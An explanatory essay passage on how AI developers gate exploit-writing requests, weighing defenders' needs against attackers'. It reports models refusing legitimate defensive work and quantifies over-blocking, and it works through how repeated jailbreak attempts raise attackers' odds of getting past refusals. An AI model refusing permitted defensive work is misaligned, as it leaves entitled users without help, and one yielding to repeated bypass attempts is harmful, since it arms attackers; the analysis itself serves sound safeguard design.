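Defenders sometimes need working exploits too. A maintainer with hundreds of reports may want proof that a flaw is dangerous before dropping other work. A company deciding which updates can wait may not want to rely on ratings such as Microsoft's, since Mythos Preview took full control through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. A security team may want to attack its own server to check that a patch or filter works.

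Attackers and defenders can send requests that look the same. Meta acknowledges that it is difficult to separate offensive from defensive behaviour cleanly, and says it will try to block fewer legitimate requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defence, and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 950 defenders and 50 attackers each ask for an exploit, and a filter based only on the content of the request blocks 90% of each group. It blocks 855 defenders and 45 attackers. If the company verifies 600 of the defenders and exempts them, the filter still blocks 45 attackers but only 315 defenders. In this example, verification reduces the number of blocked defenders by more than half, and those still blocked are the ones who can't prove who they are.

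Refusals are also less secure than they appear from a single percentage. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker with ten tries would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. That calculation leaves out OpenAI's separate classifiers and account monitoring, and repeated attempts should make an account easier to spot. But a defender may give up after one wrong refusal, while an attacker has a reason to keep trying.

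A developer could let everybody request a proof of concept and reserve working exploits for verified users. This would suit memory errors, where a crash usually convinces the maintainer that the bug is real, but it would work badly for logic errors. If a program fails to check whether a user may read a file, the obvious way to prove it is to read the file, so the proof of concept is nearly the same as the exploit. Logic errors made up much of what Unit 42 found in small open-source packages, whose volunteer maintainers are among the people least likely to have verified access.
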